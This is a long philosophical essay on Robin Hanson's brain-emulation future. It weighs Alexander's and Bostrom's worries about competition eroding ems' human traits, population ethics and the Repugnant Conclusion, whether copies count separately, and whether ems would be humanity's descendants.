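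### Ending a copy after an hour

The reading group's organiser, summarising Bostrom, wrote that turning off a copy is in a sense killing a person. Armstrong disliked the em world partly because it would be full of death. Hanson replied that any competitive future contains a great deal of "death", broadly defined, but that individuals need not feel terror, because that depends on their psychology and how they think about it. The 1994 essay gives a reason to expect calm, because ems who saw the end of a copy as forgetting an evening would accept more profitable jobs than ems who saw it as dying, so selection would favour them.

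Death can harm an emulated worker, or em, even if she does not fear it. Suppose an em starts a copy of herself at nine o'clock to read a contract and ends the copy at ten. If the two count as one person, she has lost an hour of memory, a small harm. But if they are two people, the copy has died, with decades of memories and an hour of life of its own.

Suppose a worker and a copy made to do an hour's work are two different people. If the hour was pleasant, the copy may be better off than if nobody had made it. But it could go on existing after the hour, and whether ending it then is a serious harm depends on what makes death bad. If death is bad because it frustrates a person's plans, the copy loses little if it wanted only to finish the job and expects the original to carry on with everything else. If death is bad because it takes away a good future, the copy loses as much as anyone would,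 even if it doesn't mind being ended.

A firm that retired every copy to a slow speed could not compete with one that ended its copies, even though running a retiree would cost only about a thousandth as much as running a worker at normal speed. If hour-long copies filled a job round the clock, a year of work at normal speed would produce 8,760 retirees. Running them all would then cost nearly nine times as much as running the worker, and their number would keep growing. Merging a copy's memories back into the original would be kinder, but Hanson's essay lists merging among the advances that might end the em era.

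A copy's hour of work might be better than an ordinary worker's because, like the surgeon in Alexander's example, the copy would never face the last hour of a long shift. But it would also have no holiday or evening with friends to make up for a dull task, so almost all the good in its life would have to come from the work.

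## Whether competition would strip away what makes these lives valuable

Much of the evidence that ems would be content depends on their minds staying human. But Hanson expects about 1,000 useful mind tweaks, and competition would push ems to adopt any that made them cheaper or more productive. Over time, an em world that started with recognisable people could become one whose workers had lost interest in love, jokes, music and everything else except their work.

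### Alexander's argument

Scott Alexander makes this objection in his Slate Star Codex review. He starts with how easy it would be to experiment on ems. A psychiatric drug affects the whole brain and body, so doctors worry about side effects. An em has no body to harm, and its makers could apply the equivalent of a drug to one small region of its brain. Researchers could test a tweak on thousands of copies of an em and restore any damaged copy from a backup. Alexander thinks the main obstacles to such research today are practical and ethical, and that the em world would remove both.

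Alexander expects sexual desire to be the first thing lost. He quotes a passage from Hanson's book which says that ems may suppress it with tweaks that work like castration, perhaps with an on-off switch, because sex takes time and attention and ems don't need it to reproduce. Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, replies that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already suppress sexual desire, and he expects the em world to adopt such tweaks almost immediately.

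Stimulants such as Adderall help people concentrate, and their main drawbacks are addiction and damage to health. Neither would matter much to a mind with no body and a recent backup, so employers would have little reason not to keep their workers permanently dosed. These workers would lose the ability to let their minds drift, as well as their leisure. Alexander mentions a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts to wonder about philosophy. Alexander says the em's employer could raise its dose instead of deleting it.

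The last tweak is control over reward through wireheading, which means stimulating the brain's reward centres directly. Surgeons can already do this with electrodes. An em that controlled its own reward would hardly need leisure, since it could feel pleasure at any time. Alexander thinks an em whose boss controlled its reward would be far more abject than a slave. Hanson expects little slavery, partly because slaves work less well than free people. But a boss who decided what felt good to a worker could make her want to obey. With stimulants as well, employers could have workers who never thought, or wanted to think, about anything except their task.

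Most people might find this horrifying and still be unable to stop it, because employers would need only the few who agreed. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply at Overcoming Bias explained the incentive. Researchers might find a tweak that lets an em do the same work with 10 per cent less processing power, and charge 5 per cent of its wages for using it. The cheaper contract lawyer in the earlier example costs $16,000 a year to run and works for $17,000. The tweak would cut her running costs to $14,400, so she could work for about $16,200 even after paying the fee. Her tweaked copies would take over the trade, and the researchers would collect 5 per cent of its wages until somebody found a better tweak. The financial incentive would be the same whether the tweak removed wasted computation or her sense of humour.

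### An economy with nobody in it

Alexander sees tweaked ems as a stage on the way to what he calls the Ascended Economy. He took the idea from the philosopher Nick Land, though he warns that he may have misread him. He imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to football. The company then replaces the inventor with a design algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with a program. Each change raises profits. Later, an investment fund run by an algorithm owns the company, and the batteries go into trucks that carry raw materials to other companies like it. Such an economy could keep growing, and even spread into space, without benefiting anyone.

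Many readers doubted that an economy could operate without human customers in this way, and Alexander soon conceded much of the point. In Slate Star Codex's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he reasoned that the first companies have to sell to people, and later ones either to people or to companies that do, so every chain should end in human demand. Two companies could form a closed loop if one made mining robots out of steel and the other used the robots to mine more steel, but nobody would have a reason to pay for such a loop, so it could arise only by accident. He still worried that, with a hundred layers of companies between a mine and a customer, small mismatches at each layer might add up to a large one. He also did not expect the future to look like this, because superintelligent AI would probably come first.

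These concessions help the owners of the economy more than its workers. A few billion biological humans could live very well off the labour of trillions of ems whose lives had nothing of value in them. Hanson's case depends mostly on how good the ems' lives are, so it would fail in that world even though the humans prospered.

Alexander's final step is weaker. He sees "almost no interesting difference" between a fully tweaked em world and the Ascended Economy, and he is not sure what it would mean for such ems to be conscious, since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness. The two economies might well produce the same goods, but if the ems feel anything, it matters a great deal to them whether the feeling is pleasant. Alexander partly admits this when he says that generous wireheading would make the em world a milder version of one where everything has become "hedonium",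 matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. People who think only pleasure matters would welcome that. Anyone who treats the tweaked em world as worthless has to believe either that the ems feel nothing or that feeling good is not enough to make their lives valuable.

Nick Bostrom had already separated these two possibilities in *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004). In his first scenario, uploaded people hire specialised mental modules to do their arithmetic, then to find their words and make decisions about their personal lives. Anyone who prefers to think for himself is like a hobbyist who knits his own cardigans, and he loses out to people who hire modules. In the end, society might be very rich but contain no complete minds and nobody conscious to enjoy the wealth. In the second scenario, the workers are still conscious, but humour, love, games, art and friendship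 have disappeared because non-stop drudgery pays better.

Bostrom doubts that play and art would survive the way the peacock's tail has, as a means of showing off. Uploads would not need to attract mates, he argues, and an auditor could inspect their minds directly, much as lenders now trust bank statements more than Rolex watches. People who kept their old interests might live on indefinitely on their own property while their share of the world's wealth shrank. He would still call that a disaster because of what others could have done with the remaining resources. He thinks only a single authority with no outside competitors could prevent it, since any smaller power that protected such people would fall behind. But he argues only that we have no good reason to be confident that competition will preserve what we value. He does not predict either scenario, and his claim is much easier to defend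 than Alexander's forecast.

### Hanson's defence of human traits

In his reply at Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Our mental habits arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so he thinks it makes more sense to repair and reuse them than to discard most of them. Workers who take breaks get more done, however motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. People who think only about the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who attend to relationships and office politics. Love and sex help people form and keep relationships.

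The summaries on the book's website give another reason to expect only modest changes. Hanson thinks the brain's design is too complex for ems to lose any major human capacity completely, and that they are more likely to become less inclined towards art, sex or parenting. He expects the features that support social life, and those we share with other mammals, to last longest. He also predicts that ems will tend to be married, because married people are more productive.

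Whether competition favours a given trait is an empirical question, and the evidence is best for breaks. Hanson's figures on mental fatigue imply that workers should spend roughly a tenth of the day resting. A drug that made them keener to work would not necessarily reduce their need for rest. But employers could keep ems fresh without giving most of them breaks. In an example from Alexander's Slate Star Codex review, one em takes a holiday every day. Each morning, its employer makes a thousand copies, which work for twenty-four hours and then end. Every copy remembers a life of constant holidays. Because breaks are useful, employers would have a reason to preserve the ability to enjoy a holiday, but 99.9 per cent of the ems in this example are working at any moment.

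Hanson gives no measurements to show that wandering minds find enough problems and opportunities to make up for the lost attention. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, *How Human Are Meditators?*, he considers an em with a weakened default mode network, a group of brain regions that are active when people rest or daydream. He quotes Sam Harris's book *Waking Up*, which reports that people's minds wander 46.9 per cent of the time and that they are less happy when this happens, even if their thoughts are pleasant. Meditators try to quiet the same network. Because earlier studies had mostly compared meditation with rest, *Meditation leads to reduced default mode network activity beyond an active task* (2015) compared it with another mental task, and still found less activity in the network. Barrios (2019) cites findings that meditation also increases psychological well-being. Hanson therefore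 asks whether ems with a weaker network would be enlightened or "empty shells", since he thinks they can't be both.

According to the description Hanson quotes, people use the brain's default mode network to remember their own past, imagine the future, understand other people's feelings and judge right and wrong. A meditator quiets this network temporarily and by choice, and can still worry about her sister afterwards. An em whose employer had cut it back permanently might not be able to. The meditation research also doesn't measure whether people work better with a quieter network, so we can't infer from it what employers would choose.

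Hanson's two answers about mind-wandering also support different conclusions. If it is useful, employers will leave it alone. If it mostly makes people anxious and distracted, losing some of it may be good for ems, but employers would then have good reason to remove it. He can fall back on the second answer if the first fails, but he can't use the meditators to show that ems would keep their minds as they are.

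His point about relationships conflicts with some of his own forecasts. On the book's website, Hanson predicts that firms will know each clan's reputation, so workers can concentrate on being useful instead of looking good in evaluations. A copy that lasts an hour has no career to advance through office politics. He also told Fitch that ems would be more docile than people today and "probably less creative", because few jobs reward creativity. Employers who don't want creativity are unlikely to pay for daydreaming. On the other hand, Hanson expects many ems to work in teams that firms create and end as a unit and almost never break up. The members would mostly socialise with one another, so friendship between colleagues seems more likely to survive than most other human pleasures.

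More generally, a trait's usefulness to our ancestors doesn't show that it will last. Bostrom makes this point about happiness in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2017), a blog excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*. Moderate cheerfulness may have helped hunter-gatherers by making them popular, but it might not help modified ems in virtual offices. Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, goes further and lists our inability to become Bostrom's mindless outsourcers among the present limits that technology may remove. If he is right, our minds have stayed whole partly because we have never been able to outsource their parts.

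Hanson concedes much of this. He told Fitch that he simply assumes ems are hard to modify, and in his post on meditators he accepts that people may someday understand ems well enough to change them substantially. In his reply to Alexander, he doubts only that unthinking workers would be the most productive early in the em era, and he offers no assurances about the long term.

That is reasonable for a forecast, but it protects fewer lives than it seems to. The era would seem to a typical em to last a thousand years or more, which is a long time for brain research to make no progress. Most em lives would also come late in the era. If the number of ems doubled every month for two years and their average speed stayed the same, seven-eighths of their total experience would fall in the last three months. Most em life could therefore be less than fully human even if ems remained fully human for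 the first twenty-one months.

### An em who loves only her work

Suppose a contract lawyer loves her work and has no other interests. Whether her life is good depends largely on how she became that way.

The emulated lawyer may have loved work this much before anyone scanned her. She enjoyed drafting contracts at law school, and at parties she would rather have been reading one. Hanson's reply is strongest here. He points out at Overcoming Bias that the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics, and that Alexander himself writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding job as a psychiatrist. Admiration is poor evidence about welfare, since people admire workaholics partly for what they produce and can admire a scientist whose life was miserable. But the lawyer also solves problems, understands what her clients are afraid of and takes pride in a well-made clause, and it would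 be odd to insist that her life must be bad because she has no hobbies. Alexander grants that it is hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people who happily work eighteen hours a day because selection favoured that temperament. He objects out of loyalty to his own values instead.

Suppose instead that a tweak has left her unable to think about anything but contracts, and she enjoys each one exactly as much as before. She could no longer notice if a contract was going to ruin somebody, if a colleague had been crying, or if she had grown bored after thirty years and wanted to try something else. She would also have no way to discover that another life suited her better. Anyone who thinks that welfare is just good feeling has to say that her life goes equally well despite these losses.

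The workers who frighten Alexander most are those who cannot think about anything except their task, and Hanson's workaholics are a poor guide to them. Alexander himself can put down an essay and think about his patients or dinner. Hanson accuses him of seeing value only in his brief hours of leisure, but someone can love his job and still be frightened of being unable to think about anything else.

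The third possibility is that her employer controls her reward. She would enjoy a contract whatever it said, and if the firm moved her to sorting invoices, she would soon enjoy that too. Her pleasure might be as strong as ever, but it would have little to do with the work. Many people would hesitate to say she loved her job, although those who think only pleasure counts could still call hers a good life.

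Bostrom argues that owners would choose whichever mood made their workers most productive, so ems could not count on enjoying their work. He thinks the em economy "could be quite paradisiacal" if that mood were joyful eagerness, but the workers' lives could be dreadful if it were an anxious fixation on not making mistakes. The most productive mood might differ between trades, and owners could produce some moods just by choosing when to copy an em. In his conversation with Hanson, Fitch mentioned a passage in Hanson's book about artistic industries that would use ems with bipolar disorder, copied just as a manic phase was about to begin.

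Bostrom thinks it would be valuable to keep some means of intervening if things went badly, and perhaps a way for ems to choose death if their lives became worse than not existing. Hanson expects ems usually to have a right to suicide. That right would protect the first lawyer but do little for the third, because an employer who controlled what she wanted could make sure she never wanted to use it.

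## Adding up trillions of lives

Hanson's case could succeed even if the typical em's life contains only slightly more good than bad, because a trillion small surpluses may add up to something very large. Total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the greatest sum of welfare over everyone who ever lives, makes this reasoning exact. Hanson has never said that he holds this view, but it is probably the simplest theory that would support his scores.

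### How the sum works

The philosopher Michael Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, uses positive numbers for welfare that makes life worth living and negative numbers for welfare that makes it worth not living. Zero is a state in which it makes no difference to someone whether she carries on or ceases to exist. The value of an outcome, V, is the sum of these numbers:

V = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

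Here w₁ is one person's welfare, w₂ is another's, and n is the number of people who ever live. Multiplying n by average welfare gives the same total. The total doesn't depend on who the people are, when they live or whether they have bodies.

In an invented example, 8 billion biological humans each have a lifetime welfare of 50, for a total of 400 billion, and a trillion ems then join them.

| Future | Humans' welfare (billions) | Ems' welfare (billions) | Total (billions) |
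|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Humans and 1 trillion ems at +1 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,400 |
| Humans and 1 trillion ems at −1 | 400 | −1,000 | −600 |
| Humans and 10 trillion ems at +1 | 400 | 10,000 | 10,400 |
| Humans and 10 trillion ems at −1 | 400 | −10,000 | −9,600 |
| 1 trillion ems at +1, all human welfare lost | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

At +1, an em's life is worth a fiftieth of a human's, yet the ems together contribute two and a half times as much as the humans. At −1, they make the future worse than an empty world, which would score zero. Adding more ems amplifies their effect, good or bad, but can't turn a bad em world into a good one. Whether the future is good therefore depends much more on whether average em welfare is above zero than on how many ems there are.

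The number of ems does affect how much human loss they could make up for. If all human welfare disappeared, a trillion ems would need average welfare above 0.4 to replace it. Ten trillion would need an average above only 0.04, and with enough ems, almost any positive average would be sufficient.

An average can also hide a few terrible lives. Suppose nearly all ems have lives at +1, but thieves have stolen and tortured some copies, whose lives are at −100. If one em in 101 had such a life, the average would be zero. Even if the typical em would be content, it still matters what happens to the unluckiest one per cent.

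Nobody can measure welfare this precisely. Huemer says that when we imagine a poor life, we could easily mistake a welfare of −1 for a welfare of 2, because we have to weigh many different goods and bads against each other. He offers this as a reason to distrust people who recoil from a world of modest lives, but it is just as much a reason to distrust anyone who feels sure that em lives would be slightly good. In the example, an error of three points per em comes to 3,000 billion, seven and a half times the welfare of all the humans. The physicist Adrian Kent points out in *Replication Ethics* (2017) that if ems feel nothing, they presumably have no ethical weight, in which case the total falls back to 400 billion.

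### Time for minds that run fast

The example gives each em a single number for her whole life, which leaves open whether to measure the length of that life in clock time or experienced time. Hanson's typical em experiences a thousand years in one calendar year. If a trillion such ems run for two calendar years, they live 2 trillion years in clock time and 2,000 trillion in experienced time. Eight billion humans who each live for 80 years live a total of 640 billion years. The ems therefore have about three times as much life as the humans in clock time, and about three thousand times as much in experienced time.

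Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think experienced time is the right measure of how much someone gains from a longer life. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, doubts this, but he discusses a thought experiment that persuades many people of it. Tiny probes record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system from birth to death. After she dies, engineers use the recording to simulate her life several times, once in less than an hour and once over decades. Every run produces the same experiences in the same order, so every run seems to contain the same amount of good and bad feeling.

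Mogensen replies that this argument assumes its conclusion. He adds that even if the runs contain equal welfare, some deeper feature of the experiences might explain this, rather than their felt duration. The second reply does little to weaken Hanson's case, because he needs only the result that running a life faster doesn't reduce its welfare.

Mogensen also makes a more troublesome point, based on a theory that consciousness consists of brief moments with unnoticed gaps between them. On this theory, time seems to pass slowly when the moments come closer together, so a minute of pain that felt longer would be worse because it contained less unconsciousness. But the gaps can only shrink to nothing. For an em's minute to hold a thousand times as much feeling as ours, conscious moments would have to take up no more than a thousandth of our waking lives. Mogensen admits that the theory is conjectural,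 and he doesn't claim to have shown that clock time is what counts.

Counting lives in clock time also has an odd consequence, which is that a total utilitarian should want to slow every em down as far as possible. The cost of running an em rises in proportion to its speed, so the money that runs one em at a thousand times human speed could instead run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed. In a calendar year, each of the million would experience less than nine hours, but together they would live a million years of clock time. Few people would think this a good use of the hardware, which is some reason to count experienced time instead.

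### The Repugnant Conclusion

If small amounts of welfare add up without limit, enough of them can outweigh anything. Derek Parfit drew out this implication in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) and called it the Repugnant Conclusion. Nebel states it in *Totalism without Repugnance* as the claim that for any number of excellent lives, there is some number of lives barely worth living whose existence would be better. In the invented example, 401 billion people at +1 would be better than 8 billion people at +50. The larger population need not consist of people. Nebel's example is a vast population of oysters or newborn infants whose short lives contain only mild pleasures, which could be better than ten billion flourishing human beings.

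Hanson's comparison on LessWrong is different because the ems are extra and nobody gives up an excellent life, which philosophers call "mere addition". Many people who would refuse to trade 8 billion happy lives for 401 billion drab ones could accept that adding the drab lives does no harm. In the scores he gave Caplan, however, Hanson ranked a future in which ems outlive biological humans well above one with biological humans alone, which is closer to the Repugnant Conclusion.

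It is harder than it looks to accept the addition and refuse the exchange. Huemer, adapting an argument of Parfit's, compares three worlds.

| World | Who lives in it | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Small and happy | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million |
| Mixed | The same million people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million |
| Crowded | The same 100 million people as in the mixed world, all at 3 | 300 million |

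The mixed world seems better than the small one, because the original million are slightly happier and everyone else has a life worth living. The crowded world seems better than the mixed one, because the same people share a larger total of welfare more equally. If both comparisons are right, the crowded world must also be better than the small one. Repeating the argument with larger numbers and lower welfare leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

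Hanson's em world resembles the mixed world. Rich biological humans live alongside a much larger number of poor ems, and governments could make the two groups more equal. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, which would be a powerful reason to give it to the digital minds. As the number of ems grew, an equal basic income would fall below what a human needs to survive. Someone who welcomed ems as an addition and also believed in equal treatment could therefore support policies that left biological humans destitute. To avoid this, she would have to argue that people have a right to keep what they own, or that governments have a special duty to biological humans.

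Creating more ems is also not a mere addition from the standpoint of the ems who already exist. In the contract lawyer example, each new copy lowered the pay of those already at work. Bayesian Investor Blog's *turning the repugnant conclusion into utopia* (2009) makes the general point that nobody can defend creating new minds as harmless addition if it reduces the welfare of existing ones.

### Whether competition would maximise the total

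A participant in an online discussion of Hanson's scenario thought it "far, far worse than the ordinary Repugnant Conclusion". In Parfit's comparison, the crowded world at least has greater total welfare, because he stipulates that it has enough people and enough resources to make each life worth living. A competitive economy guarantees neither condition. It might produce huge numbers of people with lives barely worth living, but far fewer than the same resources could have supported, and total welfare might even fall.

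The wage argument shows how this could happen. Whoever pays for another copy considers what the copy will earn and whether its life will be worth living, but has no reason to consider how much the copy will lower other ems' pay. Suppose stopping at 200 billion ems would have left each with a welfare of +10. Their total would be 2,000 billion, twice that of a trillion ems at +1. Cheaper labour would benefit customers and owners of capital, but many of them would already be rich, so the extra money would probably help them less than it would have helped the ems.

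Rivalry could waste resources in other ways. Another participant, summarising Hanson's views on expansion into space, said that groups who use all their resources to acquire more matter will overrun groups who don't. Hardware used for weapons, or for probes that build more probes, produces no welfare unless somebody eventually uses the matter to live on.

These objections don't refute Hanson's narrow comparison. If ems whose lives are worth +1 each are added and humans lose nothing, total welfare rises, even if a better-managed economy would have raised it twice as much. But the objections do rule out the idea that competition automatically produces the em world a total utilitarian would choose.

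The conflict between the number of lives and their quality might also be milder for ems than for people with bodies. Bayesian Investor Blog argues that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant mainly because evolution made creatures that suffer when they have fewer resources than they evolved to use, and that any respectable civilisation would engineer this suffering away. Cheap virtual comforts would help, but engineers would also have to change how minds respond to scarcity, and Hanson assumes that ems are hard to modify.

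### Reasons for accepting the conclusion

Some philosophers think the Repugnant Conclusion is true. Huemer points out that everyone who would exist in either the small world or the mixed one has a selfish reason to prefer the mixed one. The original million gain a point each, and the others would rather live at 1 than not live at all. He thinks it would be strange to call a change bad when it is good for everyone it affects.

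He also tries to explain why so many people find the conclusion absurd. When we compare two worlds, we tend to ask which we would rather live in, and so ignore how many others get to live. We also can't picture large numbers. A million people and a billion people feel much the same to us, so we hardly notice the main advantage of the crowded world. And we underestimate how small amounts accumulate. If someone could fold a sheet of paper a thousandth of an inch thick in half fifty times, it would be about 18 million miles thick, though most people guess less than a hundred feet.

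These are good reasons not to rely on a first reaction to a figure like a trillion, but they apply to bad lives as well as good ones. Someone who can't feel the difference between a billion and a trillion will also fail to appreciate how terrible a trillion slightly miserable lives would be.

Huemer also thinks that we favour people who already exist. Suppose Jon and Mary are considering a third child, who would have a good life but make theirs slightly worse, and a friend advises against it. They have the child, Sally, anyway. Twenty years later, the friend tells the whole family over dinner that it would have been better if Sally had never been born. Most people would find the advice reasonable and the remark outrageous, although the friend has made the same judgement twice. It is likewise easier to say that nobody should create ems than to say so to an em who is enjoying her life. Part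 of the outrage may only be about manners, though, since the remark could be true and still be cruel to make in front of Sally.

A weaker position has attracted more support. In 2021 more than two dozen scholars, including Stéphane Zuber and the philosopher William MacAskill, issued a joint statement about the Repugnant Conclusion. According to Hyde (2023), in *The Problem with Longtermism*, they said that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of population ethics, and that implying it does not by itself make a theory inadequate. Someone could agree with both claims and still think the conclusion is false.

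Hyde objects that MacAskill's only reason for accepting the conclusion is that its premises are "close to indisputable", and that this is what makes it a paradox. Hyde is right that strong premises do not settle the matter when the conclusion seems plainly wrong, since we could be more certain that the conclusion is false than that every premise is true. Huemer's list of biases is useful because it gives an independent reason to doubt our reaction to the conclusion. That reason is weaker if people still have the reaction after learning about the biases, as many philosophers do.

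People also disagree about what a life barely worth living is like. A reader quoted on Scott Alexander's later blog, Astral Codex Ten, says it might be fairly decent by our standards. He argues that evolution made us cling to life even in great hardship, so someone on the edge of suicide is probably well below zero. If he is right, the crowded world is more attractive, but Hanson's case is harder to make, because ems would have to live fairly decently before they added anything to the total.

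A translator who joined the online argument about Hanson's scenario had a loving spouse, a cat, a holiday to look forward to and no wish to die. But if someone had offered to create another translator to live the same life from the beginning, the translator would have replied, "Why on earth would you want to do that?" Huemer sets zero welfare at the point where it doesn't matter to someone whether she continues in her present state. The translator's life was worth continuing by that test, but the translator could not tell whether those 56 years had contained more good than bad. For ems, the important question is whether a life contains more good than bad, because somebody has to decide to create them.

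### Reasons for refusing it

Many people who reject the conclusion think that a world can lose something no quantity of small pleasures would replace. Parfit proposed that losing any of life's finest things, such as Mozart's music, makes the world worse even when people gain a great deal overall. Huemer objects that this could make it more important for a few people to hear Mozart than for millions to have food and medical care. He also finds it hard to see why nothing could make up for losing Mozart's music when we would still have Haydn's, which is only slightly worse. Parfit's proposal gives little reason to oppose an em world where biological humans survive and keep their music, but much more reason to oppose one where they die out and the ems have lost interest in everything but work.

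Others deny that we have any reason to create happy people, however many there are. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality is about making people happy, not about creating happy people. On this view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and not existing harms no one. The happiness of a trillion contented ems would then give us no reason to create them, while any loss to people who already exist would be a reason not to. Huemer points out that, taken strictly, the view would permit creating ten billion people who live in constant agony as long as those already alive gained slightly, which few people accept. Some philosophers therefore hold that miserable new lives make the world worse but happy ones do not make it better. On that version, any miserable ems would make an em world worse, and the happy ems would not offset this.

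Ems complicate Narveson's view because an em might be the continuation of someone alive today. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that a person could gain enormously from uploading if what matters in survival is psychological continuity. How much she gains from having many copies depends on whether their welfare adds up to a benefit for her. If it does, the em world could be better for people alive today, but mainly for the few hundred whose copies do most of the work.

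On average and critical-level views, the mixed world is not better than the small one. On the average view, only average welfare counts, and adding a trillion ems at +1 to 8 billion humans at 50 would cut the average to about 1.4. On a critical-level view, a life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some threshold above zero. If the threshold were 10, each em at +1 would count as −9. Both views avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, but they have implications that Huemer thinks are much harder to accept. On the average view, it can be better to add a few people who suffer than a larger number who are mildly happy, because the sufferers may lower the average less. On the critical-level view, enough people with lives barely worth living would be worse than a world of people in torment.

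### Whether copies count in full

The sum is right only if each of the trillion ems is a separate subject of welfare. But they would be copies of a few hundred people, and some might be almost indistinguishable. If a thousand copies of a surgeon start from the same saved state and enjoy the same first minute of work, that minute might contain a thousand pleasant experiences or just one.

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) argues that two brains in exactly the same conscious state have two experiences. In his main argument, someone plans to copy a brain that is in agony. If identical experiences counted only once, the copy would add no suffering, so suffering would be no reason against making it. Bostrom finds this implausible, since torturing someone is no less wrong if an exact copy of his brain exists somewhere else.

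The argument becomes stronger if the universe is infinite, as Bostrom thinks likely. Every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere, whatever we did. If duplicates added nothing, nobody could ever cause any pain or pleasure, because the same experience would already exist elsewhere. The same assumption would undermine scientific measurement. We trust measurements partly because most observers who measure a temperature get roughly the right answer. But in an infinite universe, for every wrong answer, some observer will get it, and if identical observations counted only once, right answers would be no more common than wrong ones.

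This argument matters for ems that are exact duplicates, which most would not be. Two copies of a lawyer who are reading different contracts have different experiences, so even someone who thinks identical experiences merge would count both. But suppose a hospital runs one surgeon on two computers in perfect sync, so that the second can take over if the first fails. On Bostrom's view there are two streams of experience, and if the surgeon is happy, her backup adds as much to the total as a different happy surgeon would.

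He doesn't think that doubling every component inside one computer would have the same effect, because the duplicated part has to be large and independent enough to produce experience by itself. He argues that partly unreliable hardware could in some cases even produce a fractional number of experiences. Nobody could then work out the total just by counting files or machines.

Even if every copy has its own experiences, a trillion similar lives may be less valuable than a trillion varied ones. Kent imagines a choice between running the same emulated life many times and running the lives of many different people. Repeating one life would almost certainly be cheaper, because it needs only one brain scan, so anyone who judged the two options equally good should choose it. But many people would hesitate to fill a world with one person's life, however much that person enjoyed it.

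A total utilitarian can explain some of this hesitation. If discovery is good for a person, the first em to prove a theorem has something that the thousandth lacks, so their welfare may differ even if their pleasure does not. Anyone who thinks variety makes the world better in itself, however, has to count something besides welfare, and Hanson's world of a few enormous clans would have little variety. But a thousandth copy's pain seems just as urgent as the first's, and discounting repeated pleasures without discounting repeated pains would make the em world look worse.

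Short-lived copies raise a further problem for critical-level views. Suppose that a year of an em's work is worth +1 and the critical level is 10. If one em does the whole year's work, her life counts as −9. If 8,760 copies work an hour each and every copy counts as a separate life, we subtract 10 for each, and the same year of work counts as −87,599. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that this kind of dependence on where one life ends and another begins is a reason to reject such views and accept the total view. If the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its parts, the total is the same however we divide the hours into lives.

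### Better than one alternative

If the total view is right, copies count in full and the average em's welfare is above zero, then the em world is better than a future in which humans carry on without ems. But it may still not be the best future available, or even a particularly good one by total utilitarian standards.

An em inherits a human brain's capacity for pleasure and pain, which evolved to spread our ancestors' genes, not to make them happy. A few moments in a fire could end an ancestor's chance of having more children, while no single meal could improve that chance nearly as much. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution may therefore have made our worst pains more intense than our greatest pleasures. We also get bored with pleasures that last. Designers of entirely new digital minds could leave out these limits. They would also have no special reason to make the minds human-sized,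 or to use hardware for something like our detailed vision, which seems to add little to how well a life can go.

If a designed mind could have a welfare of +10 on the same hardware that gives an em +1, replacing a trillion ems with designed minds would raise the total welfare from that hardware from 1 trillion to 10 trillion. A total utilitarian who preferred ems to humans because ems produce more welfare would have the same reason to prefer designed minds to ems.

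That need not mean leaving biological humans or ems with nothing. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to the most efficient digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, the third option would be about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. For humans, it might also be more than 90 per cent as good as getting everything themselves, because the digital economy would be so rich. They think the main difficulty is making sure the larger party keeps to the bargain.

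Hanson would probably answer that people can make only small adjustments to whichever future arrives. But these adjustments could matter more than whether ems arrive at all. In the example, adding a trillion ems at +1 raises the total by 1 trillion. Rules that protected stolen copies or limited copying would raise the total by 2 trillion if they raised average em welfare from −1 to +1.

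## Whether emulations would be humanity's descendants

Total welfare is the same whether or not the people in a future are related to us, but many people care whether they are. A future full of strange people is easier to welcome if they are our great-grandchildren, and Hanson invites readers to see ems that way when he calls them our descendants. Whether he is right determines whether humanity would continue or be replaced if ems outlived biological humans.

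### Four meanings of "descendant"

"Descendant" can mean a biological child or grandchild, someone who inherits a mind, someone who inherits a culture or, more loosely, a future being whose good we have reason to care about.

| Meaning | Would ems qualify? |
|---|---|
| Biological offspring | No. A scan copies a brain and involves no egg, sperm or birth |
| Inheritor of a mind | Yes, but mostly from the few hundred people whose copies do the work |
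| Inheritor of a culture | Yes at first, and less as em culture changes |
| Being whose good we have reason to care about | Yes, if ems have experiences that can go well or badly |

In his review at Econlib, Caplan writes that to him, "and I believe almost everyone else", our descendants are the biological humans. He cites no survey, but Hanson's own students once gave answers that support Caplan's claim. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes asking a class what sort of robots they would want in the future. Most wanted weak ones that would stay low in status. When he asked what should happen if he chose to become a robot himself, they said he should lose all human privileges.

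An em would inherit a mind more fully than any child does, because it would start with everything its original remembered and could do, while a child gets half of each parent's genes and none of their memories. But ems would descend from only a few hundred people and would be, at best, distant relations of everyone else. Hanson did not count other people's ems as the reader's descendants when he wrote in 1994 that people who don't want to be widely copied should get used to "their descendants becoming a declining fraction of total wealth and population".

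Culture is easier to share. Ems would start out with our languages, laws, mathematics and jokes, which they would owe to far more people than were scanned. They would also change what they inherited, and Hanson says on the book's website that ems "reject many of the values we hold dear". Inheriting a culture is also a very broad test of descent, so Hanson can count AIs as descendants too. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argued that fighting AIs for being strange would be a huge evolutionary mistake, because natural selection selects for instincts that make creatures favour their descendants.

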